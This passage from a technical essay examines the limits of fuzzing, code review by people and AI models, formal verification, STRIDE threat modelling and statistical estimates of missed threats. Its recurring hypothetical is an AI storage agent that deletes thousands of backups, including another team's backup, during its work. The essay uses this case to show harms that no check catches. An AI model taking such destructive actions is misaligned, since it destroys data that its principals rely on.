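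Fuzzing can do this because its test oracle is generic. Rules such as "the program must not crash" and "the program must not read memory outside the space it has reserved" apply to almost any program, so the tester does not need a specification. For other rules, the tester needs to know only a little about the program's purpose. A file that a program compresses and then expands should come back unchanged, and two calendar programs should agree on whether 1900 was a leap year.

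However, the faults that fuzzers find belong to a category that is already on the list. Developers could list crashes once for all programs. Fuzzing allows millions of runs, and its oracle flags almost every crash. If the fuzzer generates a million storage accounts for the agent, it may find a file name that makes the agent crash. But if the agent deletes thousands of backups during those runs, the fuzzer may report nothing, because each deletion ended normally.

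Most harms have no generic oracle because they depend on circumstances outside the program. A computer can detect a crash, which is unwanted in nearly every program. It can also detect that the agent has deleted a file, but whether the deletion is harmful depends on what people meant to do with the file. A rule against all deletions would flag the agent whenever it did its job, while a rule against deleting only the files that someone needs would require a list of those files.

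A generic rule could have helped more with one of the Therac-25's two known faults than with the other. A check for arithmetic overflow could have flagged the counter that went from 255 back to zero, without any information about radiation, though it would also have flagged counters that programmers let wrap around on purpose. The editing fault left the machine with a beam setting and a turntable position that were each valid, and only someone who knew the machine could tell that the combination was dangerous.

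People who explore a system without a script can contribute some of this knowledge. Researchers tried four techniques on an open-source medical records system. Automated analysis of the source code found the most vulnerabilities, but testers who explored the running system freely found more severe ones. Each technique found vulnerabilities that the other three missed.

### People reviewing code that AI wrote

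*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also examines how closely people reviewed changes in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code over time, but human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on changes from automated accounts. The researchers conclude that the volume of AI-written code is stretching human review. However, comments are only a rough measure of attention, and a cleaner change needs fewer of them.

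Reviews have also become slower in teams that use AI heavily. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per proposed change rose by 91% in these teams. Longer review times are compatible with fewer comments per line if the changes have grown longer. If heavy reviewing loads cause misses, as the Chromium OS data tentatively suggest, more faults should get through as the volume of code grows, but neither paper measured this.

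*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a poll of 300 engineering leaders at large companies, in which 81% said that their organisation's use of AI coding tools had contributed to an outage or similar incident within six months. Respondents also estimated that 35% of AI-written code went into use before their teams fully understood it. These are managers' impressions, and the company that ran the poll sells debugging tools.

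*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers trusted AI-written code too much and skipped critical review. Relying on AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help, and those with help became worse at reading and debugging code. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one by Braz and colleagues to compare how people review AI-written and human-written versions of the same change.

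### AI systems as reviewers

Many teams have responded to the extra code by having a second AI model review it. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such systems on 174 real changes to open-source Python projects. Each change had introduced a fault that developers later repaired, so the researchers knew what the systems should find. The best two systems found about a third of the faults. Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged the product by the quality of its comments would have greatly overestimated how many faults it found.

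The researchers used an AI model to remove faults that a reviewer could not infer from the code change alone. If the filter worked, reviewers would find a smaller share of all faults than they did in the test, because the full set includes faults that depend on knowledge of the wider system. But newer models may do better than GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested models of similar age over several rounds of review, also found consistently low recall in two specialised review tools.

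Shen and colleagues used newer models and a different kind of fault. They took 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework, from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each change was meant to fix a reported problem, and all 90 had passed the benchmark's tests. However, 55 were wrong according to a stricter set of tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three levels of effort, for 810 reviews in total. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

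| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, about 9%. The researchers estimate that about one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. If a reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones, about one in eleven of the changes it accepted would be wrong. That is an improvement for a few cents per review, but the share of wrong changes would still be more than half of what it was. One of the researchers' affiliations is Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review in this way, but the result does not obviously make the product look good.

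The most important qualification is that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the issue may not have required what the failing test checked. The stricter tests came from the Django developers' repair, which could include behaviour that nobody had requested in writing. Without those 32 changes, the data no longer support the finding that more effort helps. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore have involved requirements that they could not have worked out from the issue's text. The researchers could notice these gaps because they had the official repair for comparison, which a team reviewing a new change does not have.

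## Software with mathematical proofs and the assumptions outside them

Code review and testing miss many faults, even when the threat model lists the harm those faults could cause. Formal verification can rule out such faults. Developers write the specification in a mathematical language and construct a proof that the program meets it on all inputs, under stated assumptions. A program called a proof checker then confirms every step. If a correctly proved program still causes harm, either the specification has a gap or an assumption is false, so proofs make it unusually easy to see what a list of requirements leaves out.

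The developers of the imaginary storage agent could put a small program between the AI model and the delete command, and prove that the program never deletes a file opened in the last 90 days. They would let d be the number of days since anyone opened the file, and prove for every value of d, not just the values a tester picks, that the program deletes the file only when d is greater than 90. If the programmer wrote "90 days or more" by mistake, the proof would fail at d = 90, the one case that two tests with full branch coverage missed.

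Once the programmer corrects the error, the proof succeeds. Fifty passing tests could not rule out a failure rate of about 6% for this harm. The proof reduces that rate to zero, provided that the storage service reports the right dates. But d is 400 for the other team's backup, so the program deletes it without violating the theorem.

The proof checker is rarely the weak point. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is a good task for AI models because the checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects any invalid proof they produce. Users still have to trust the specification, the tools around the checker, and the libraries, operating system and hardware on which the program runs. Engineers call all of this the trusted computing base.

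### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of the same data on several servers, which must keep the copies consistent even if messages are lost. The rules the servers follow to do this, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to implement.

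The researchers spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and specifications, guessed what might be wrong and tested their guesses. They also wrote a fuzzer that disturbed the programs' environment by duplicating and reordering network messages, cutting disk writes short and returning false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it, and they checked all three for bugs known from unverified systems.

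| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out the same request twice would still pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, the tool around it reported success |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk |

None of the bugs were in the protocols, which the proofs covered. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. Chapar's developers had proved their result for a network that delivers messages reliably, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One bug in Verdi affected code generated from the verified part. A function ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

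The most alarming bug made IronFleet's tools accept every program, including one that asserted a plain falsehood. The package included incompatible libraries, which made the proving program crash, and another tool stopped reading the output before it reached the crash message.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to recognise repeated requests, although the server did so. Without this protection, a client that resent a request to add one to a counter could add two. The researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not require the protection, and they documented this in a code comment. The protection worked, but the proof would not have stopped a later programmer from breaking it.

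Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and checks whether the proof still passes. If the proof still passes, the program contains a protection that the specification does not require. Few tools search for gaps in a specification automatically, but this one can only remove protections that someone has already written. The mutants that researchers use to score test suites have the same limit.

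For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the verified prototypes have far fewer features and users. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample, while 390 were in storage and management tools. The proofs seem to have prevented some of the bugs that are hardest to avoid, but those bugs were not the most common.

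### A valid proof and insecure Wi-Fi

In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described a serious weakness in WPA2, the standard that protected all modern Wi-Fi networks. They pointed out that WPA2 had appeared secure for over a decade. Researchers had proved that its handshake, the exchange of messages when a device joins a network, kept the encryption key secret, and that its encryption method was secure.

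The handshake's four messages confirm that the device and the network both know the password, and they produce a fresh key. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, then numbers the packets it encrypts so that it never uses the same number twice with one key. Because messages can get lost, the network may send the third one again. When that happened, many devices reinstalled the same key and restarted the numbering. They therefore encrypted some new packets with the same key and number as old ones, and an attacker within range could exploit the repetition to read packets.

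The KRACK attack did not reveal the key or let anyone impersonate a device during the handshake, so what researchers had proved about the handshake remained true. Their model did not include the step in which a device installs the key, so they could not use it to state that a device must install the key only once. The security of the encryption method depended on the numbers never repeating. As the verification company Galois notes in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the proofs covered only portions of the protocol, and the harm arose between two of them, the handshake and the encryption.

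Conventional testing against the standard would not have helped either, because the weakness was in the standard, so a device that followed it correctly could still be vulnerable. Vanhoef found the problem when he was rereading code he had read many times and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

Other researchers later built a model of WPA2 that allowed numbers to repeat. Without countermeasures, the model reproduced the attack. They then proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret, which showed that mathematical proof could address the problem once the model included it.

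### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Until recently, formal verification was impractical for most projects because it took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source code libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and fixed some of them before proving the code safe.

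The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software. The fuzzers reach each library through small test programs, which serve as entry points. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that the proofs cover 239 such entry points for all inputs under 64 MB. A fuzzer could only ever try a tiny fraction of these inputs, which number more than 10^150,000,000.

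The proofs are also far too long for people to read. Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives their length in its title, while Keles (2026), *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines. A user has to rely on the proof checker and read the guarantee. A typical guarantee is that a single-threaded test program, built from the library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to the size limit. It does not cover multithreaded use, other programs that use the library, builds for other chips, other kinds of error, or larger inputs.

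| Part of the guarantee | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|
| Single-threaded | Faults that depend on the timing of parts running at once, such as the Therac-25's editing fault |
| Test program | Library functions that the test program does not call, and other ways of calling the ones it does |
| Built for RISC-V chips | The different machine code that a compiler produces for other processors |
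| Memory error | Wrong results, leaked secrets and other harm that a program can do without misusing memory |
| Inputs up to the size limit | Faults that appear only with larger inputs |

Some of these gaps are easy to manage. A program that uses one of the libraries can check file sizes and refuse files of 64 MB or more, rather than assume that every file is smaller. The choice of processor is currently a bigger restriction. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that the x86 processor family is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. The announcement also presents a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, so this gap may close soon.

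The restriction to memory errors will last longer. A verified program could write passwords to a log, like the program that Braz and colleagues gave their reviewers, and then exit normally without a memory error. It could also get the dose wrong when it unpacks a compressed medical record. According to EconoTimes, the proofs also rule out failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code, so it can cover other harms, but only ones the programmer thought of.

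The proofs cover all inputs, while fuzzing tests only a sample. Both use much the same criteria for correct behavior, however, so a wrong dose would still pass.

### Bugs around a verified compression program

A 2026 report illustrates where faults remain in newer verified software. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. According to one of the main theorems, compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone would not make lean-zip useful, since a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it.

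*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer used a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million runs in total, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

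It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved any theorems. That code tried to reserve as much memory as the archive specified, so a tiny file that specified an enormous size crashed the program. The usual unzip program first checks the specified size against the file's real size.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for a block of data, the runtime added 24 bytes to the block's size. If the size was close to the largest number the computer could hold, the sum wrapped around to a small number, as the Therac-25's Class3 counter did when it passed 255. The program then read data into a space that was far too small. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A proof in Lean could not have revealed it, because all such proofs assume that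 the runtime works correctly.

Lean's chief architect had presented lean-zip as verified end to end. A user could easily have assumed that this included the part that opens archives. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified."

### Which assumptions a proof brings into the open

Supporters of verification can fairly reply that none of these cases involved a false theorem and that the proved parts did very well. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to make ordinary software fail, but a verified part fails to meet its specification only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the first.

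Writing a proof also exposes faults before the proof is finished. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that putting a program into mathematical form makes people and AI models reason explicitly about its behaviour and assumptions. They cite Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to do this for one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of repairs from a couple of short prompts. *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from category.xyz, describes a payment system in which every accepted transaction must be able to cover its fees. Formal verification of that system found bugs that leading AI models had overlooked.

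Developers can then concentrate their checking on the assumptions. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the components where bugs occurred typically had only a few hundred lines, and the researchers' tests for them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example from Google DeepMind, in which AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, or 0.4% of the total. They also connect the security of the protocol to the machine code that devices run, whereas the WPA2 proofs dealt only with an abstract model.

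That greatly reduces what people have to trust, though 26,000 lines is still more than all of Chapar. People have to review those lines for errors and omissions, and the experiments on code review give little reason to expect reviewers to find them all.

A proof exposes the assumptions its steps use, because the checker rejects a step that lacks support, but it can leave other assumptions unstated. Chapar's developers could answer the bug reports by pointing to the network behaviour they had assumed, since their theorem depended on it. But the theorem that WPA2's handshake keeps the key secret holds whether a device installs the key once or twice. The proof needed no assumption about installation, so nobody had to write one down where others could question it. Likewise, the proof about the storage agent uses dates and never needs to mention backups.

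Wayne, who teaches TLA+, a language for specifying system designs, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that developers need a property before they can verify it. Some properties are also awkward to express. A TLA+ formula describes one sequence of states at a time, such as a traffic light turning from green to yellow to red. It can state that nobody ever deletes a labelled backup, but it can't directly state that the owner could always have recovered the file, because that concerns what might have happened in other sequences. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

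## The STRIDE study: measuring and estimating overlooked threats

A proof can only rule out harms that somebody has written into the specification. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many threats people write down when they follow STRIDE, a method Microsoft developed for finding security threats in a system's design. They had 57 master's students apply it to a newspaper's publishing system. In the main part of the study, teams found an average of 36% of the threats that two of the researchers considered applicable.

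The true share was probably lower, because that calculation leaves out any threat the researchers also missed. Statisticians can estimate how many threats are missing without a reference list by comparing what separate teams find, but these estimates are too low when the teams think alike.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

A STRIDE analysis has four steps. Analysts first draw a diagram of how information moves through the system, showing running programs, data stores, the people and outside systems that use them, and the data flows between them. They also write down their security assumptions, such as whether the system checks passwords.

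They then look up which of six threat categories, whose initials spell STRIDE, apply to each element: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. All six apply to a running program. Only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to people and outside systems.

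The third step uses threat trees, which are checklists arranged as branching diagrams. A tree starts from a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and branches into leaves, which are specific ways of carrying it out. The reference book for STRIDE has 12 trees. Analysts go through the relevant leaves and keep those that apply under their assumptions. Finally, they document each threat as a short scenario and note where the system could prevent or detect it. These notes lead to security requirements.

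In the publishing system, journalists prepared a digital newspaper, subscribers read it, and advertisers placed ads matched to readers' interests. Much of this went through a program called the Internal Service. The invented examples below show what a team might write for that element.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the Internal Service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user or program | A fake copy of the service collects subscribers' passwords |
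| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission | An intruder rewrites an article while the service is handling it |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action | An advertiser denies ordering a campaign, and the service has no record of the order |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees private information | A competitor reads tomorrow's edition |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A flood of requests stops subscribers from opening the newspaper |
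| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | A subscriber gains an editor's right to publish |

In the first two years of the study, the students had to assume that the system had no login checks, kept no logs and did not encrypt its connections. The repudiation example therefore applies, but a leaf about weaknesses in an encryption protocol does not, because there is no encryption to break.

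Suppose a reader who is addicted to gambling often opens articles about betting, so the service shows him casino advertisements and he loses his savings. The harm fits none of the six categories, because nobody posed as someone else, altered data, denied an action, saw private information, blocked the service or exceeded their rights. A team could complete all four steps without considering it. With STPA, the hazard analysis method that starts from losses, the team would at least ask what readers could lose. STRIDE also needed an extension to cover privacy, and Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had earlier helped to write it.

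### What the students found and missed

Microsoft had never published figures on how well STRIDE works, and Scandariato and colleagues knew of no earlier measurements. In the first two years, they observed ten teams analyse part or all of the publishing system. In the third year, four new teams added login checks and access controls to the system before analysing it.

| | First two years | Third year |
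|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 16 |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The hourly rates exclude the time teams spent documenting threats, and including it lowers the first rate from 1.8 to 0.9. The students had about ten days to finish the work at home and more training than most of Microsoft's practitioners, who reportedly received two hours at most.

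About four in five of the threats the teams reported were correct, so their main weakness was missing threats. Recall ranged from 8 of 60 applicable threats for one team to 53 of 55 for another. Two very successful teams raised the average, and the median team found only about a quarter of the applicable threats.

Teams that spent more time did not find detectably more threats. Teams that rated the search as harder did find more, perhaps because they had a better idea of how many there were to find. Most students called the method easy or of normal difficulty, which suggests that they did not realise how much they had missed. The researchers found no particular threat that the teams consistently overlooked, and suspected instead that the trees were too large, with 16 leaves for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service.

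An incomplete analysis can still be useful. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after they used STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that users would log in but did not specify how, and none of their access rules mentioned deleting information. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real system. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the system.

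### What the reference list could not contain

To calculate recall, the researchers needed a list of the threats each team should have found. Two of them went through the leaves of the threat trees together and decided which applied to the publishing system under the stated assumptions. This gave about 60 threats per team. They counted each leaf once, however many elements it affected. Counting every element separately would have given an average of 214 threats, but STRIDE's documentation allows analysts to treat similar elements as one.

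Everything on the reference list therefore came from the trees. If a threat was missing from the trees, or if both experts wrongly dismissed it, overlooking it did not lower a team's measured recall. Suppose there were 30 such threats. A team that found 21 of the 60 threats on the list would have a measured recall of 35%, but it would have found only 23% of the 90 real threats.

A team that noticed one of those 30 threats would not have received credit for it either, because the researchers accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly corresponded to a leaf. Reporting the harm from casino advertisements, for example, would have counted as a false positive and lowered the team's precision. This scoring suits the study's purpose, which was to measure how well people apply STRIDE, but it cannot also measure how well STRIDE covers the harms a system can cause.

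### Replications and a case from the car industry

In the two common versions of STRIDE, analysts go through the diagram either element by element or by each interaction between elements. An experiment with 110 students compared the two versions. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated it with 45 students.

| Experiment | Version | Precision | Correct threats per hour |
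|---|---|---|---|
| Original | By element | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Original | By interaction | 0.58 | 3.27 |
| Replication | By element | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Replication | By interaction | 0.43 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a clear difference between the versions in precision or speed. The replication did not measure recall. Its precision was about half that of Scandariato's students, so STRIDE does not always give high precision. Most participants in the replication worked in pairs and had about two hours for the analysis. The marking was also strict, since a threat without a description or an assumption counted as wrong. One pair had 7 correct threats and 63 false positives.

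Professionals were more precise in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), for which Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed two teams from the car industry analysing software for updating a vehicle's control units from a phone. Each team had six hours. One used ordinary STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first identify the most valuable assets and then look only for threats to those.

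| Priority of threat | Found by the STRIDE team | Found by the eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 |

The researchers judged none of the reported threats to be wrong, although 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 reports had too little detail to assess. However, the STRIDE team missed half of the high-priority threats that the other team found. It had considered some of the places where these threats occurred but seen no possible attack, and one of its notes was "Repudiation is not a problem."

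Tuma and colleagues had no complete list of threats, so they could not calculate recall. But each team's findings can serve as a partial list for checking the other team's. The STRIDE team found 6 of the 13 threats that the eSTRIDE team found, or 46%.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists use the same kind of comparison, called capture–recapture, to count animals. To estimate the number of frogs in a pond, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the frogs. A 2015 column from USENIX, a computing association, introduced the method to security researchers and mentioned its use in correcting the US census.

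Suppose one team finds 20 threats, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 threats, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the threats, there must be 30 in total. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different threats, so both missed about 5. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ threats and share m, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, which statisticians call the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

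The calculation assumes that the second team's threats are a fair sample of all threats, including those that neither team found. This assumption fails if both teams use the same incomplete checklist. Suppose the system really has 50 threats, but the checklist covers only 30 and neither team looks beyond it. The first team finds 20 of the 30, and the second finds 15. If they work independently, about 10 threats will appear on both lists, as before. The formula again gives a total of 30, which would leave 5 threats missing, when the real number is 25.

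The formula has estimated the length of the checklist. Adding teams with the same checklist would only make that estimate more precise. The rule of three has the same weakness with unlisted harms.

The estimate can be too low even when both teams consider every threat, because some threats are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 obvious threats, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team finds 22 threats and the two share 16.6. The formula gives about 29 threats instead of 60. Real teams often concentrate on the same kinds of threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) notes that non-experts in earlier studies reported many tampering, information disclosure and denial-of-service threats, while experts covered the categories more evenly.

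The formula can also give an estimate that is far too high if two teams divide the system between them, because they will then find very few of the same threats. Whoever does the calculation also has to decide when two differently worded reports describe the same threat.

### The estimate for the car software

For the car software, the formula gives 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats. The teams found 19 different ones between them, so about 7 would be missing. The statistician Chapman's version for small numbers adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 13 × 14 / 7 − 1 = 25. The 95% margin of error is about nine threats either way, so the number missing could be from zero to about 15.

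The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in counting the overlap. The study's text mentions five threats that only the eSTRIDE team found, but its table implies seven. If the teams had shared eight threats rather than six, the estimated total would drop from 26 to 19.5.

For the high-priority threats alone, the calculation gives 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, which is the number the teams found. This is weak evidence that they missed none, because the formula always gives the number already found when one team's list contains the whole of the other's. Both teams also began with the people and outside systems in the diagram, where some of the high-priority threats were, so they found several of the same threats early on. This increased the overlap and lowered the estimate.

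For medium-priority threats there was no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero. For low-priority threats it gives 6 × 4 / 2 = 12, compared with 8 found. The estimate of 12 may well be too high, because eSTRIDE is designed to skip less important parts of the system. With biases in both directions and so few threats, the overall estimate of 26 is only weak evidence that some threats remained. A comparison with a third team that used a different method would be more informative than a finer calculation.

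### Inspectors and AI models with shared blind spots

Researchers have applied capture–recapture to software inspection since at least 1992, treating each inspector's findings as one catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reviews this history and reports that the method fails when inspectors' findings are not independent. Theodoro's experiments instead use the method to estimate how many AI agent actions are missing from every log. They show that the estimate can be badly wrong with no sign of the error in the result.

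Having several AI models inspect the same software is much cheaper than hiring several teams, but the models' findings are not independent. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models 265 real code changes from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had a known security flaw. Individual models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and the best four each found about three quarters.

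If those four had missed flaws independently, all of them would have missed the same flaw about once in 256 cases (¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼), or roughly once in the whole test. But all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. Nearly all the models found the easy flaws, while even the best four found only about half of the hard ones. This pattern makes overlap estimates too low.

The estimate also depends on matching findings correctly. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but had given the wrong explanation. An analyst who matched reports by location alone would have counted many of these as shared discoveries, which would lower the estimate further.

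Models can also produce the same false finding. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist, until a single practical test disproved it. The paper suggests that agents may agree because they share training data, and concludes that a unanimous verdict should not raise confidence by itself. In an overlap estimate, a shared false finding would look like evidence that the search was nearly complete.

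Capture–recapture has still begun to spread to AI security work. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint that uses it to estimate how complete a language model's audit of a web application is, treating each angle of the audit as a separate catch. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for red-team findings about an AI model or agent. Red-teamers who all worked from one list, such as Microsoft's list of agent failures, would have the same problem as two STRIDE teams using one checklist.

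### The chance that the next finding is new

Another method uses repeated findings instead of two lists. Suppose testers send in 200 reports about the imaginary storage agent, and 12 of the problems they describe appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report describes a new problem is then about 12/200, or 6%, because that is the chance that a report picked at random from the 200 describes a problem absent from the other 199.

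This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes and I. J. Good later published. It estimates the share of future reports that will be new, not the number of undiscovered problems. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, argue that this share is more useful for deciding whether to release software, because ten defects behind an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

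They call the estimate an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect, but it is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, a program had 20 equally common defects and users sent 50 reports. The average estimate was 8.1%, slightly above the true average of 7.7%, but in 43% of the simulated samples the estimate was below the true risk. A developer with a single set of reports would not know whether the estimate was too low.

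Small samples are a serious limitation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With 95% confidence, the error for N independent reports is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N). For 100 reports, that is about 52 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. For 10,000 reports, it is about 5 points. Errors are usually smaller than this worst case, but a threat modelling workshop produces dozens of findings rather than thousands.

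Fuzzers produce millions of results, so the method suits them better. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme compares a fuzzer to a biologist looking for new species. A species could be a path through the program. If a million inputs have produced 50 paths that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million. If no input has caused an error yet, the first error would also be a new species, so the chance of an error on the next input is at most about 50 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to predict the risk that would remain if the fuzzer ran longer, which can help developers decide when to stop.

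Böhme limits the claim to errors within the fuzzer's search space. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the estimate also depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, so a path that is rare in fuzzing may be common among users. For unlisted harms, the definition of a species is the bigger problem. When the storage agent deletes another team's backup, it takes the same path through the code as when it deletes any other old file. The fuzzer would already have run that path thousands of times, so the harmful deletion would not count as a new species.

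Good–Turing can also estimate how incomplete a search by AI models is. Snyk (2026), which sells a security scanner, ran Claude models on the same code five times with the same instructions. The models reported 161 distinct problems that were not on Snyk's reference list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. The other 59 must have appeared two, three or four times each, so there were between 308 and 426 appearances. Dividing 80 by these totals gives a Good–Turing estimate of 19% to 26%. In another run, roughly one in four or five reports of problems outside the reference list would therefore be new, although some could be false alarms.

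### Language models as threat modellers

People already use language models to suggest STRIDE threats, but researchers have rarely given a model a complete design and counted the threats it missed. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight models, in 52 configurations, could classify security threats to 5G mobile networks by STRIDE category. Some of the models had extra training in telecommunications or security. Larger models generally did better, but the improvements were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Even a model that classified every threat correctly could still fail to identify threats it wasn't given.

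Research on code gives a better idea of how models search for several problems at once. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with between one and nine security flaws each. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files that contained one, but 46% in those that contained nine. Nearly everything it reported was correct. The students who used STRIDE also had good precision and poor recall. The models in this test are old, and finding flaws in code is not the same as finding threats in a design. Even so, a short list of correct threats from a model is no reason to think the list is complete.

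Models may be more useful alongside tools that work differently. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the paper behind Snyk's repeated runs, compared Claude models with Snyk's scanner, which analyses code without running it. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the reference cases of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but only 8% of those in which a program failed to limit its use of resources. Snyk had built the reference list from the scanner's own results, so the scanner scored 100% in every category and the comparison cannot show what it missed.

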